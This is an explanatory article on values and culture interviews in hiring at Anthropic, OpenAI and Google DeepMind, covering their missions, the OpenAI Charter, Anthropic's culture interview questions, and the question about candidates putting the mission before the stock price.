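# Mission and values interviews in hiring at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

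## What is a values interview, and why do AI companies hold one?

A values interview is a job interview, or part of one, in which an employer assesses a candidate's motives, ethics or commitment to the organisation's purpose. Three leading developers of artificial intelligence ask applicants such questions: Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

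Candidates go through much the same process at all three companies: a written application, a call with a recruiter, skills tests and a final round of interviews. OpenAI's *Interview guide* has the most detail. A recruiter or hiring manager first talks with the candidate about work history and "motivations and goals". The candidate then does one or more skills assessments, such as paired coding or a take-home project. The final round takes four to six hours, with four to six interviewers, over one or two days. Google DeepMind's guide for candidates describes initial interviews, skills interviews, final interviews and a decision, and the company expects the process to take four to ten weeks. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) covers application questions, take-home assessments and live interviews.

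The companies place their questions about values at different points. Anthropic gives every candidate a separate "culture interview", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and its application form has a question about motives too. Behbahani, Parkyn and Rosca, in *Applying for technical roles*, describe an older DeepMind process for research scientists, in which recruiters asked about motivation in the first conversation and came back at the end for a culture interview about the mission. DeepMind also expects any employee who refers a candidate to vouch for that person's "alignment to our mission and values", so some screening happens before the first call. OpenAI lists "alignment with our mission and values" among the things it looks for, without tying it to a particular stage. (Alignment is also the name of a research field, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. "Mission commitment"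 is a less confusing term for a candidate's support for the company's stated purpose.)

### Three missions and one contested term

Each company sums up its mission in a sentence. OpenAI's is to "ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity", as its chief executive, Altman (2026), writes in *Our principles*. Anthropic's is to "ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI", according to Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) in *Claude’s Constitution*. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Google DeepMind's is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", according to *Finding humour in AI*, a careers page.

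Despite their similar wording, these missions require somewhat different beliefs of a job candidate. OpenAI's names AGI, artificial general intelligence, so a candidate who thinks AGI is impossible or undesirable would have trouble endorsing the mission as written. Anthropic's describes a transition that the world will go through no matter who builds the technology, and a candidate can want that transition to go safely without wanting it to happen. DeepMind's mentions neither AGI nor a transition, although elsewhere on its website Google DeepMind describes AGI as a possible driver of "one of the greatest transformations in history".

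There is no agreed definition of AGI. In 2018, OpenAI defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Systems that only match people would not meet that definition. Altman has also used a looser description, "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker", which Semafor quoted. Someone could reasonably think that today's AI agents meet the looser description but not the 2018 one. A candidate who tells an interviewer "I believe in AGI" is therefore making a fairly vague claim.

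### The OpenAI Charter

The 2018 definition comes from the OpenAI Charter, a one-page statement of the company's mission and the principles for pursuing it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered the Charter on 10 April of that year. OpenAI lists the Charter first in the general reading it recommends to candidates, so it is the closest thing the company has to required reading for the interview.

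Two of the commitments in it are unusual for a company. In the first, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI adds that it expects to need a lot of money and will try to minimise conflicts of interest "among our employees and stakeholders" that could get in the way of broad benefit.

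The other commitment is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage AGI development turning into a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The promise leaves several questions unanswered, most importantly who decides whether a rival's values are good enough.

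In a less often quoted passage on technical leadership, OpenAI argues that it has to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy "alone would be insufficient". A reader who agrees with the whole Charter accepts both that OpenAI should try to build AGI and that it should be ready to hand the lead to somebody else.

It is unclear how much of OpenAI's Charter still applies. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026, but in April 2026 Altman published five new operating principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They repeat the mission but leave out the duty to humanity and the promise to stop and assist; Euronews (2026) drew attention to the missing promise. The closest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and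 "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further with its work. That is a weaker commitment, since a company can collaborate with a rival without giving up the lead.

The wording of OpenAI's mission has also changed, so a candidate who reads widely about it will find several versions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's nonprofit changed its mission statement six times over nine annual US tax filings, and the 2025 form no longer refers to safety. OpenAI says the words changed "to serve the same goal". In its interview guide, the company says it wants people who are passionate about building "safe AGI for all of humanity".

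### What the interviewer may be testing

"Values" covers at least four different qualities in these interviews, and a person can have any one of them without the others.

A values interview can look for four things. The first is concern for safety, meaning whether the candidate takes seriously the harm that AI could do. The second is support for AGI as a goal, which OpenAI made explicit in 2023 when it put "AGI focus" first among its core values, a short published list of the qualities it expects of staff. The third is loyalty to a particular company's mission or founding document. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, includes the principle "Put the mission first" and describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions". The fourth is ordinary conduct, the honesty and teamwork that any employer would like. OpenAI looks for collaboration and openness to feedback,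 Anthropic calls itself "high-trust, low-ego", and DeepMind tells candidates to admit when they do not know an answer.

Concern for safety is easy to confuse with loyalty to Anthropic. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the company is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They call this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Someone who shares every fear behind that argument but thinks the bet is a bad one would do well on a test of concern for safety and might do badly on a test of mission commitment. An AGI enthusiast who thinks the risks are overblown could do well on the second test and badly on the first. Either person might be easy or difficult to work with.

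The distinction matters when a company changes course. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. The company cited competitive pressure and a lack of regulation, while critics implied that it was moving away from its founding identity. An employee chosen for loyalty would presumably have gone along with the change, while one chosen for concern about safety might have objected or might have found the company's reasons convincing. The word "values" can cover both loyalty and concern about safety, so it doesn't make clear which of the two an interview tends to select for.

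### Three kinds of question

Interviewers have three main ways of getting at all this. They can ask about motive, about past conduct, or about an imagined case.

The standard question about motive, and the easiest for candidates to anticipate, is some form of "Why this company?" In 2025, Anthropic's application forms asked "Why Anthropic?" and wanted an answer of 200 to 400 words, according to Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants*. A spokesperson told Burleigh that the company was looking for "signals on what candidates value" and therefore wanted answers written without AI. Two months later Anthropic relaxed the rule, and it now lets applicants polish their own first draft with Claude. Exponent, a firm that coaches candidates, tells its customers that every interviewer at Anthropic also asks the question in person.

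Some questions are about a candidate's past conduct. Axios reports that Anthropic's interviewers ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. For many of its interviews, DeepMind recommends the STAR method, in which candidates describe a situation, the task it presented, the action they took and the result. Questions like these are useful because interviewers can ask about the details of a real episode. A Bloomberg reporter who spoke to applicants said in a television interview that candidates used to describing projects find it odd to be asked how they felt about their decisions.

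A hypothetical question puts the candidate in a situation that has not arisen. One applicant told Axios that an Anthropic interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Nobody can check the answer against events, and it is easy to say the noble thing. But the interviewer can observe whether the candidate's reasoning accounts for what would be lost and who would lose it.

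Each kind of question can test more than one of the four qualities. "Why OpenAI?" may draw out enthusiasm for AGI, loyalty to the company or worry about safety, depending on the candidate and the interviewer's follow-up questions. It is therefore hard to tell from a question's wording what the company is measuring without knowing what counts as a good answer.

### Why the companies ask

The reason closest to the companies' missions is that AI is consequential. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes staff as making "critical decisions" every day and calls shaping the future of AI "a responsibility and a privilege". Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity* appeals for people who share the company's drive to build AI "safely and responsibly". The underlying argument is that if AI could do great harm, it matters what the people building it want, because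 no job description will cover every choice they make. This is persuasive for a researcher who decides how to train a model but less so for someone who runs payroll, and Anthropic holds its culture interview with everybody.

Trust among colleagues is a better reason to screen the whole staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in February 2026 that he spent a third of his time or more on the company's culture, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Amodei wanted everyone at Anthropic, which then had about 2,500 employees, to have "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". He said that he could speak to staff without a filter because "we try to hire people that we trust". That benefit depends at least as much on what employees believe about the screening as on its accuracy. An interview that measured motives badly could still make colleagues trust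 one another, at least until something went wrong.

Companies also hope that people with a common purpose can act together without detailed rules. Anthropic writes on its careers page that the mission lets staff "act swiftly together" and keeps competing goals from dividing them. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that as the company grew, it became nearly impossible for Dario Amodei to weigh in on every technical and product decision. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to its AI, Claude. Askell and colleagues prefer to give Claude good values and judgment over strict rules, since rules often fail to anticipate a situation, and they compare this with the trust people place in experienced professionals. But shared values can replace rules only if they are specific enough to guide decisions. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, has said that staff should be able to leave a room saying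 "I'm going to do X differently because of cultural value Y".

That remark comes from Bain Capital Ventures' *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei on How To Maintain Your Startup’s Culture in Hypergrowth* (2024), where Amodei also makes a more practical argument. She says interviewers judge character even when nobody asks them to, and without guidance they go by "vibes" and favour people like themselves. She thinks it is fairer to name the qualities the company wants and assess them as objectively as possible. In her account, candidates also learn from the interview what sort of place Anthropic is.

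Anthropic has publicly argued for its values interview far more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind have for theirs. OpenAI calls dedication to its mission the "one thing that we all have in common", and DeepMind asks candidates to consider how its mission "resonates with you personally", but neither says much more in its guide for candidates.

### How to read the evidence

Company pages show what an employer has decided to tell candidates. They are good evidence of policy but much weaker evidence of what happens in interviews. DeepMind, for instance, promises to assess everyone on "clearly defined criteria" but does not list them in its guide. Pages also go out of date, as the older account of DeepMind's four phases may have.

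Named executives and recruiters can explain what the interview is meant to do. Daniela Amodei led recruiting at OpenAI and at the payments company Stripe before co-founding Anthropic, so she knows what the culture interview is for. But an executive speaking in public is also promoting the company and has no reason to dwell on the good people it turned away.

Many anonymous posts are on Blind, a site where employees discuss their workplaces without giving their names. Each post is one person's account, and readers cannot tell whether it is true. Rejected candidates also seldom know why they failed. Posts can disagree even if everyone is honest. A former Anthropic employee told Axios that the company suggests questions to its interviewers without fully scripting them, so two candidates may have had different interviews. Anonymous sources in news reports deserve somewhat more weight, because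 the reporter normally knows who they are.

Coaching firms hear from many candidates and can notice patterns that no single applicant would. They also make more money when the interview seems harder. IGotAnOffer tells readers that Anthropic's culture interview "can be daunting" and offers one-on-one practice with a coach on the same page. Bloomberg puts the average spending on private coaching for Anthropic's interviews at $4,600. A coaching firm's list of questions is probably accurate, since customers would complain if it were not, but its advice on how much preparation a candidate needs serves to sell its coaching.

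## What happens in Anthropic's culture interview?

The culture interview covers a candidate's values and times when those values were tested. For software engineers, it comes in the final round. *Anthropic’s Interview Process & Questions*, a guide by the coaching firm interviewing.io based on conversations with Anthropic engineers in 2026, describes a 30-minute recruiter call, a coding challenge and then four to five hours of interviews. This last stage typically has five sessions, including an hour on values. Pelaez writes in *Anthropic Culture Interview (questions and prep)*, published by the coaching firm IGotAnOffer, that the interview lasts 45 minutes and that candidates for every role and level of seniority take it.

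Most people who reach this interview have already given an acceptable reason for wanting the job, because the recruiter asks for one in the first call. According to interviewing.io, technically strong candidates fail that call because they can explain why they want to work in AI but not why they chose Anthropic. Interviewing.io has also heard that Anthropic asks references how the candidate handled conflict and ethical friction at work. This may provide some check on what candidates say about their own conduct, although referees they choose themselves are likely to favor them.

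Anthropic doesn't mention the culture interview by name on its careers page. It tells applicants for technical jobs that interviewers will ask what motivates them, and tells other applicants to expect a conversation about how they think through problems and "what draws you to this work". It holds all its interviews by video call.

Anthropic nominates an employee to conduct the interview call, according to Axios. Huxiu's Chinese-language article *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) adds that the interviewer can come from any department, while interviewing.io says that engineers get non-technical interviewers. This makes some sense, because someone from another department doesn't share a hiring manager's incentive to fill a vacancy by overlooking doubts about a brilliant applicant. But the outsider may also know too little about the candidate's field to tell a hard decision from a routine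 one.

Few of the possible interviewers have been at Anthropic long. The AI Corner's *The Face Behind Anthropic’s Success*, a newsletter profile of Daniela Amodei, puts Anthropic's staff at under 200 at the end of 2023 and around 2,300 two years later. More than nine in ten of the later staff must have joined during those two years, and they passed the same interview to get in. As the previous section described, Amodei's argument for the interview was that interviewers without guidance favour people like themselves. Letting people who passed the interview choose the next hires could bring that problem back unless their guidance is good.

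### What interviewers ask

Interviewers can depart from the suggested questions, so no list covers every interview. Huxiu describes a conversation that grows more personal. It often turns to ethical dilemmas the candidate has faced at work, and the interviewer asks repeated follow-up questions about what the candidate was thinking and why they chose as they did.

Pelaez has published the longest public list of questions. It includes what is non-negotiable for the candidate, what they did when something at work went against their values, whom they admire despite disagreeing with that person's values, and what they would do if an AI were starting to feel sad. But Pelaez took the questions from reports on Glassdoor, a site where people review employers, for jobs across Anthropic, and sorted them into five categories. Some seem to belong to other interviews. A request to present past research,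 with hypotheses and limitations, sounds like part of a research talk, and "How would you balance performance optimization with model interpretability?" would be a strange question from a non-technical interviewer. A candidate who reads the whole list will probably overestimate how technical the culture interview is.

Daniela Amodei has described another question, which asks candidates about unusual beliefs they have defended or revised, according to *Lessons from Daniela Amodei*, an online digest of her interviews. The AI Corner says the interviewer wants to know whether the candidate has ever stuck to an unpopular view when others pushed back, and can argue about basic questions without souring the conversation. Both accounts draw on a June 2025 episode of *Frameworks for Growth*, a podcast from the software company Vanta, that included a segment on "non-obvious traits when hiring". Unlike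 "What do you think of AI risk?", the question has no approved answer that a candidate can look up. The belief might concern nutrition or monetary policy. The interviewer learns how the candidate came to hold it and what happened when other people objected.

AI comes up directly. Pelaez lists questions about the risks of advanced AI and about what could happen if nobody monitored it. Huxiu reports that Anthropic wants candidates to think about AI's large-scale dangers, and that people who worry only about product flaws have trouble passing. If that is right, a candidate who talked well about chatbots giving wrong answers might still do badly if they had never considered that AI could escape human control or upend society.

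### How the questions fit the seven principles

Anthropic publishes seven principles on its careers page, and Pelaez tells candidates that interviewers will look for them in the candidate's reasoning. The company doesn't publish a marking scheme that connects questions to principles, so the pairings below are inferences from the wording of the questions and principles.

| Principle | What it asks of staff | A reported question that could test it |
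|---|---|---|
| Act for the global good | Make decisions for humanity's long-run benefit, boldly if need be | A moral quandary in which the employer's interest and the public's diverged |
| Hold light and shade | Keep both the risks and the benefits of AI in view | What do you think about the risks of advanced AI? |
| Be good to our users | Treat customers, colleagues and anyone the technology affects with generosity | No close match; follow-ups about who lost out in a quandary |
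| Ignite a race to the top on safety | Set a standard that pushes other developers to compete on safety | When did you raise the bar or set a new standard? |
| Do the simple thing that works | Judge methods by their results and not their sophistication | Which technical misjudgment of yours delayed a project? |
| Be helpful, honest, and harmless | Speak kindly and directly, and assume good intentions in disagreement | Whom do you admire but disagree with about values? |
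| Put the mission first | Let the mission settle decisions | Why Anthropic? |

Three of the seven principles (light and shade, the race to the top and the mission) are specific to an AI company. A hospital or a bank could adopt the other four with few changes. Daniela Amodei explains "Hold light and shade" most fully. In *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a podcast that the investment firm Sixth Street recorded in January 2026, she contrasts security companies, which exist to prevent bad outcomes, with companies that talk only about the good their technology will do. She says Anthropic has to do both. By that standard, a candidate who expects only catastrophe, or only benefits such as cures for cancer, gives an incomplete answer.

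The race to the top gives hiring a purpose beyond filling jobs. Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that candidates who wanted to do interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, were also interviewing at Anthropic's competitors and telling them that a team like Anthropic's would make their offers more attractive. Rival companies then started such teams. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) quotes her brother, Dario Amodei, on the effect of these conversations: "After that's happened five times, the other company gets really sick of it." A recruit who had joined for reasons unrelated to safety would have nothing useful to tell the rival.

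Principles can also conflict, and a good question might start from such a conflict. Withholding a powerful model, as Anthropic did with one because of its hacking ability, may serve the global good but disappoint users. The AI Corner reports Daniela Amodei's rule that a value that never creates tension is too vague to be worth writing down, and that a company should be able to give ten examples of any value without preparation. A coach quoted by Pelaez says interviewers want product managers to recognise when a model is too risky to ship, even if it would make money.

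The seven published principles don't cover everything the interviewers look for. When Sixth Street asked Daniela Amodei about screening candidates, she named mission commitment, integrity and collaboration. She defined people with integrity as those who have made difficult decisions "to stand up for their values, whatever those are". None of the principles requires a candidate to have done that. Amodei said there were other characteristics too, but that she didn't "want to give all the interview topics away".

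Other accounts from inside the company emphasize different qualities. Daniela Amodei said in an ABC News interview, quoted in Business Chief's *Dario Amodei*, that Anthropic wanted great communicators who were kind, compassionate and curious. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, the company's programming tool, told a Fortune conference that Anthropic looks for generalists, people with low ego, and "empiricists" who will drop a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong. *The architect behind Claude Code reveals the three things Anthropic looks for* (Burleigh, 2026) records no mention by Cherny of safety or the mission, but he was describing hires in general and may leave the mission to the culture interview. Still, interviewers who shared Cherny's priorities would probably prefer different candidates than interviewers who shared Daniela Amodei's. The only quality Cherny and Amodei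 both clearly want is an ability to work with other people.

### An illustration: one answer and its follow-ups

The following case is invented. It shows how an interviewer might use the question about a moral quandary.

Suppose a payroll specialist applying to Anthropic tells this story. At a previous employer, the timekeeping software had been rounding warehouse workers' shifts down by a few minutes a day for two years. The specialist discovered this in October. Their manager agreed to correct the setting but wanted to leave the back pay until after the year-end audit. The specialist feared that workers who left in the meantime would never get the money. But the specialist also had good reason to be grateful to the manager, who had protected their job during a long illness. The specialist waited a week, then went over the manager's head to the finance director, who paid everyone in November.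 The manager barely spoke to the specialist again.

This is a plausible and fairly good answer. It involves a real sacrifice and has nothing to do with AI. An interviewer could begin by asking what the specialist did during the week of waiting. The delay looks like care if they spent it checking the figures and asking a colleague in legal for advice, but more like avoidance if they mostly hoped the manager would reconsider, though plenty of decent people would have done the same. Pelaez advises candidates to be ready to say whom they consulted, which suggests this follow-up is common.

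The interviewer might then ask how the specialist felt on sending the message to the finance director, and how they feel about it now. According to interviewing.io, interviewers consistently follow up with questions about emotions. Someone who feels only pride may have forgotten the manager or tidied up the story. Regret about the friendship, together with a conviction that the workers had to come first, would suggest that both mattered to the specialist at the time. This inference is loose because people differ in how readily they talk about feelings.

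A question about the manager's side would test for the respectful disagreement that Daniela Amodei wants to find. The manager may have wanted auditors to confirm the amounts before the company paid anybody, which is a respectable reason. A specialist would show respectful disagreement by stating that reason fairly and still explaining why it wasn't good enough. If they could only call the manager callous, they might be right, but the interviewer would have some reason to wonder how they would talk about colleagues at Anthropic.

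The interviewer could also ask what the specialist would have done if the finance director had refused too. They might have resigned, gone to a labour regulator or let the matter drop. Their answer would show where their loyalty to an employer ends. The interviewer could then ask what they would do if they found the same error in Anthropic's payroll, and whether believing in the company's mission would change their response. A candidate so devoted to the mission that they would keep quiet to protect it should worry the interviewer.

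By then the interviewer would know a fair amount about the specialist's conduct but nothing about their view of AI, which would take separate questions in the rest of the hour. Two sensible interviewers could also rate the story differently. One might mark the specialist down for waiting a week, while the other might admire them for not rushing to accuse a friend.

### Why candidates compare it to therapy

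Candidates told Bloomberg that the interview feels more like therapy than an interview. Several people told interviewing.io the same, describing the questions as deeply personal and emotionally probing, and Huxiu used the comparison in a heading. These aren't three independent findings, because journalists and coaches talk to some of the same candidates and read one another's work. But the details fit the advice candidates get, which is to choose an episode that made them really uncomfortable and be ready to relive it.

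Daniela Amodei's statements suggest why Anthropic asks these questions. She told Sixth Street that as AI improves, the ability to read people and work well with them will matter more, and that the company looks for it "more than ever". Interviewers also have to probe for integrity as she describes it, because any candidate can easily say they value honesty. According to *Lessons from Daniela Amodei*, she wants to understand how candidates reason and to give them a realistic view of the company. A person who hates having a stranger ask how a decision felt might learn from the interview that they wouldn't enjoy working there. She says Anthropic has "no tolerance" for employees who avoid difficult conversations by going behind a colleague's back.

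These reasons justify asking about hard decisions, but they are less convincing as reasons to dwell on how the candidate felt, since a person can act with great integrity and describe it flatly. The interview may favour people who are practised at talking about their inner lives, through temperament, upbringing or therapy. Candidates may also have good reasons to hold back. The most serious dilemma of their career may involve a former employer's secrets or a colleague's misconduct, and refusing to discuss it could show the discretion that a company with its own secrets should want.

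The interview also differs from therapy because a therapist works for the patient, whereas the interviewer is deciding whether to recommend rejecting the candidate. Anthropic describes its interviews as "a two-way conversation" and gives candidates time for their own questions, but it doesn't give feedback afterwards. Someone who has described the worst week of their working life may therefore be rejected without learning whether the reason was their coding or their character. Rejected applicants can normally reapply after 12 months.

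One candidate told interviewing.io that Anthropic's whole process felt "easy and thoughtful" compared with other companies'. Candidates who had a bad time may be more likely to pay a coach or talk to a reporter, which would make the culture interview sound harsher than it usually is.

### How much a low rating counts

A former Anthropic recruiter told Jo Constantz of Bloomberg Businessweek, in a feature of 28 May 2026, that candidates who get a low rating in the culture interview are often not hired. This is the best evidence available on how much the interview affects hiring, because the recruiter saw decisions being made.

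Ten days later, Huxiu made the stronger claim that the interviewer has a veto and that a low score rules out even a candidate who has passed every technical interview. Huxiu may have had other information, or the claim may have become exaggerated as it was repeated. According to interviewing.io, the interviewers instead try to reach a consensus, and the hiring manager decides if they can't. Under that procedure, one firm objection blocks an offer unless the hiring manager overrules it. All three descriptions could fit the same process if the culture interviewer's "no" is usually decisive, which leads people to call it a veto, but a hiring manager occasionally overrules it.

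Coaching firms also claim that this is the interview most candidates fail. interviewing.io attributes the claim to unnamed Anthropic recruiters in its list of tips, but further down the same page it says only that the round is "where many candidates fail". Neither Anthropic's careers page nor the coaching firms give a pass rate.

Even if recruiters did say that "most candidates fail here", they could have meant either that more candidates fail the culture interview than any other session, or that more than half of those who take it fail. Suppose 100 people reach the final round, 25 fail the culture interview, and 15 fail each of the other four sessions. The culture interview would then be the most common place to fail, but three-quarters of candidates would still pass it. Readers of the coaching guides could easily think that more than half fail. The claim can't be about everyone who applies,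 because applicants rejected earlier never take the interview.

Dario Amodei said in November 2026 that Anthropic had rejected many very talented people because they lacked four qualities it requires, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *Anthropic News* (2026). He said the same standards keep employees at the company, and that two people who left had come back within two weeks and apologised. Huxiu reports that 80% of Anthropic's employees stay for at least two years, the highest share among its peers, and that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round.

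Careful selection could explain those figures, but so could the company's fast-rising share price, since staff waiting for their equity to pay out would also have stayed. Dario Amodei seems to have doubts too. A source told Axios that he has questioned whether newer employees, all of whom passed a culture interview, are joining for the right reasons.

### Can one interviewer reward both commitment and scepticism?

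Candidates get seemingly conflicting advice to care about the mission and to doubt the company. According to interviewing.io, "Thoughtful disagreement lands better than agreement." Pelaez warns against treating Anthropic as a dream employer and urges candidates to challenge its methods, and Huxiu reports that a well-argued challenge earns a lot of extra credit. Constantz said on Bloomberg television that culture interviews at many companies check that the candidate isn't odd, but at Anthropic, "They want you to be odd in many ways." She also said that the company has "a very defined sense of their own culture" and wants particular people to fit it.

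Daniela Amodei's reply, according to *Lessons from Daniela Amodei*, is that the interview doesn't demand a particular belief system. Her remarks to Sixth Street only partly support this. Two of the three qualities she named, integrity and collaboration, don't require a particular belief. Integrity, as she defines it, means having stood up for some value, and any sincere one will do. Mission commitment does require a belief, though a broad one, since the interviewer wants to know that candidates have come because "they care about the public benefit mission".

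Separate evidence suggests that the beliefs inside the company are more specific than that. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) relays a Washington Post article on how Dario Amodei leads the staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, known jokingly as "Dario Vision Quests". The Post found that these writings and talks had established "a constellation of beliefs". The article makes it likely that an interviewer holds these beliefs, but it doesn't show that interviewers screen for them, because staff could have acquired the beliefs after they were hired.

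The usual way to reconcile commitment with scepticism is to apply them to different things. A candidate can be committed to making AI safe and sceptical of how Anthropic goes about it. This works well for someone who thinks that advanced AI is dangerous and that Anthropic releases its models too quickly. They could score highly on both, and their criticism would count as evidence of their commitment.

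The interview works badly for people with deeper doubts. An engineer who thinks the dangers of AI are exaggerated may argue the point carefully and have a long record of defending unpopular views. That engineer has integrity by Daniela Amodei's definition, but would probably fail by Huxiu's account, and interviewing.io says that people who can't explain why putting safety first matters tend not to get through. A candidate who shares Anthropic's fears but rejects its bet is no better placed, since their most thoughtful disagreement would be an argument against taking the job. Anthropic advertises for sceptics, which few employers do, but like most employers it seems to welcome scepticism only until it challenges the company's reason for existing.

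*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes a disagreement that went smoothly. Vendrov visited the office in 2022, after interviews that had gone well, and told a co-founder that the government wouldn't act on AI until far too late. The co-founder said he was wrong and that serious people in Washington were paying close attention. Vendrov now regards that as the moment he decided to join. But he was writing from memory four years later, and Anthropic had already decided to hire him, so he risked nothing by disagreeing. The two also disagreed only about tactics, since both believed somebody needed to act.

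Scoring both qualities is also difficult in practice, because people tend to find disagreement more thoughtful when they already half agree with it. An employee who privately worries about the pace of model releases will find a complaint about that pace insightful, but may decide that a candidate who thinks the whole subject is overblown has a shallow grasp of the problem. Separate scores for commitment and quality of reasoning would help, provided that the interviewer could give a high mark for reasoning to someone whose conclusion they rejected. With a single overall rating, nobody could tell afterwards whether a candidate had been turned down for weak commitment or weak reasoning.

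Asking about beliefs unrelated to AI is a better safeguard, and Daniela Amodei's question about unusual convictions may be useful mainly because it allows this. An interviewer with no stake in the candidate's views on nutrition can focus on how the candidate reasons. Interviewers could then use other questions to assess commitment to the mission, with less risk of confusing it with good reasoning.

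Anthropic could measure how consistently its interviewers judge candidates by having two of them rate the same candidates independently and comparing the results. When the host of the Sixth Street podcast asked Daniela Amodei whether she had "a reliable way of screening" for the qualities she wanted, she answered that Anthropic had "perfected" its culture interview over five years, and described what it looks for. She gave no figures on how often interviewers agree, and the host didn't ask for any. The AI Corner notes that most of what the public knows about her methods comes from friendly interviews like this one. Anthropic has at least treated consistency as a goal, since it advertised for a *Manager, Recruiting Experience and Programs* to establish "scalable, consistent interview programs".

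## Why does Anthropic ask whether candidates put the mission before money?

The best-known question in the culture interview is about money. On 24 August 2026, Axios reported that one applicant, who stayed anonymous for fear of hurting their job prospects, recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic someday abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants recalled a milder question about safety trade-offs that could affect revenue. Interviewers may have asked both, since they don't have to follow a script. Any carmaker that recalls a faulty model gives up some revenue for safety, but a share price of zero would mean that Anthropic had more or less ceased to exist, and that the candidate had probably lost their job.

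Axios also quotes a writer on Blind who "was honest and said no", meaning they would not be happy if the stock went to zero. The writer had wanted to combine doing good with "building a sustaining business", and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. This is one anonymous person's impression, and Axios doesn't report whether the writer got an offer. The writer seems to have heard the question as "Would you be happy?", and almost nobody could honestly say yes to that.

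### When the question appeared

Two former employees told Axios that the question was not always part of the interview, and according to posts on Blind, it was being asked in 2025. Both accounts can be true if the former employees interviewed earlier, or if their interviewers picked other questions. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, wrote that the company was "now asking" it, which makes it sound like a response to the coming stock market listing. If the Blind posts are right, the company had already been asking it for at least several months.

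Anthropic seems to have begun asking about the stock while its shares were becoming very valuable. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, according to Fortune (2026). The company was already worried about motives in May 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it wanted to assess applicants' "genuine interest and motivations". But neither Axios nor Fore quotes Anthropic on why it asks about the stock, so any explanation is an inference from the question's timing and wording.

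### What staff stand to lose

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company sold them at $83 and they closed that day at $97.17, which valued it at $1.27 trillion, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. (Other reports put the valuation at about $1.5 trillion even at the lower price, so they must be counting more shares.)

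EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates how much of this belongs to staff. The final prospectus lists about 1.77 billion shares under employees' options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which are shares promised for later. At $83 each, they are worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. That is before tax and before subtracting the options' exercise price, which averages only $2.91 a share. The average is also far from typical. Cameron cites estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. That leaves roughly half the staff with less than a quarter of the average, though nearly all of them are still millionaires on paper.

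Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that Dario Amodei had doubts about why newer employees join. Fore's later article describes a broader worry that huge financial incentives could make it harder to keep people who care about the mission, but it seems to rest on the same report. Anthropic grew from about 2,500 staff in February 2026 to 5,300 at the end of September, so more than half of its employees had been there for less than eight months.

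Their motives also matter because employees have some formal power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' financial interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects most of the board. The company planned to issue employees a special class of share that carries votes on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with millions of dollars tied to the share price could help overrule trustees who have no financial stake. That would give Anthropic good reason to ask candidates about money, though it may not be why Anthropic asks.

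### What an answer can show

The applicant remembered a question about feelings, which are a poor guide to whether someone puts the mission before money. An engineer who has $3 million in shares and has promised to buy her parents a house would be miserable if a safety decision made the shares worthless. She might still think the company had done the right thing and defend it to angry colleagues. A candidate who wants the job only for the shares can say he would feel proud, and an interviewer who judges the answers by the feelings they express will prefer him.

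In such a crisis, Anthropic would need its staff to accept the decision. Interviewers can test for this more directly by asking what candidates would do, such as whether they would press the board to reverse the decision, what evidence of danger they would want to see first, and whether they would take a job at a rival the following week. The last question may matter most, because a company that stops work on dangerous AI achieves little if its researchers carry on with the same work elsewhere. The engineer could give good answers to all three questions while admitting that she would hate the whole experience. The man who came for the shares could also give good answers if he had prepared, but he would have to make more of them up.

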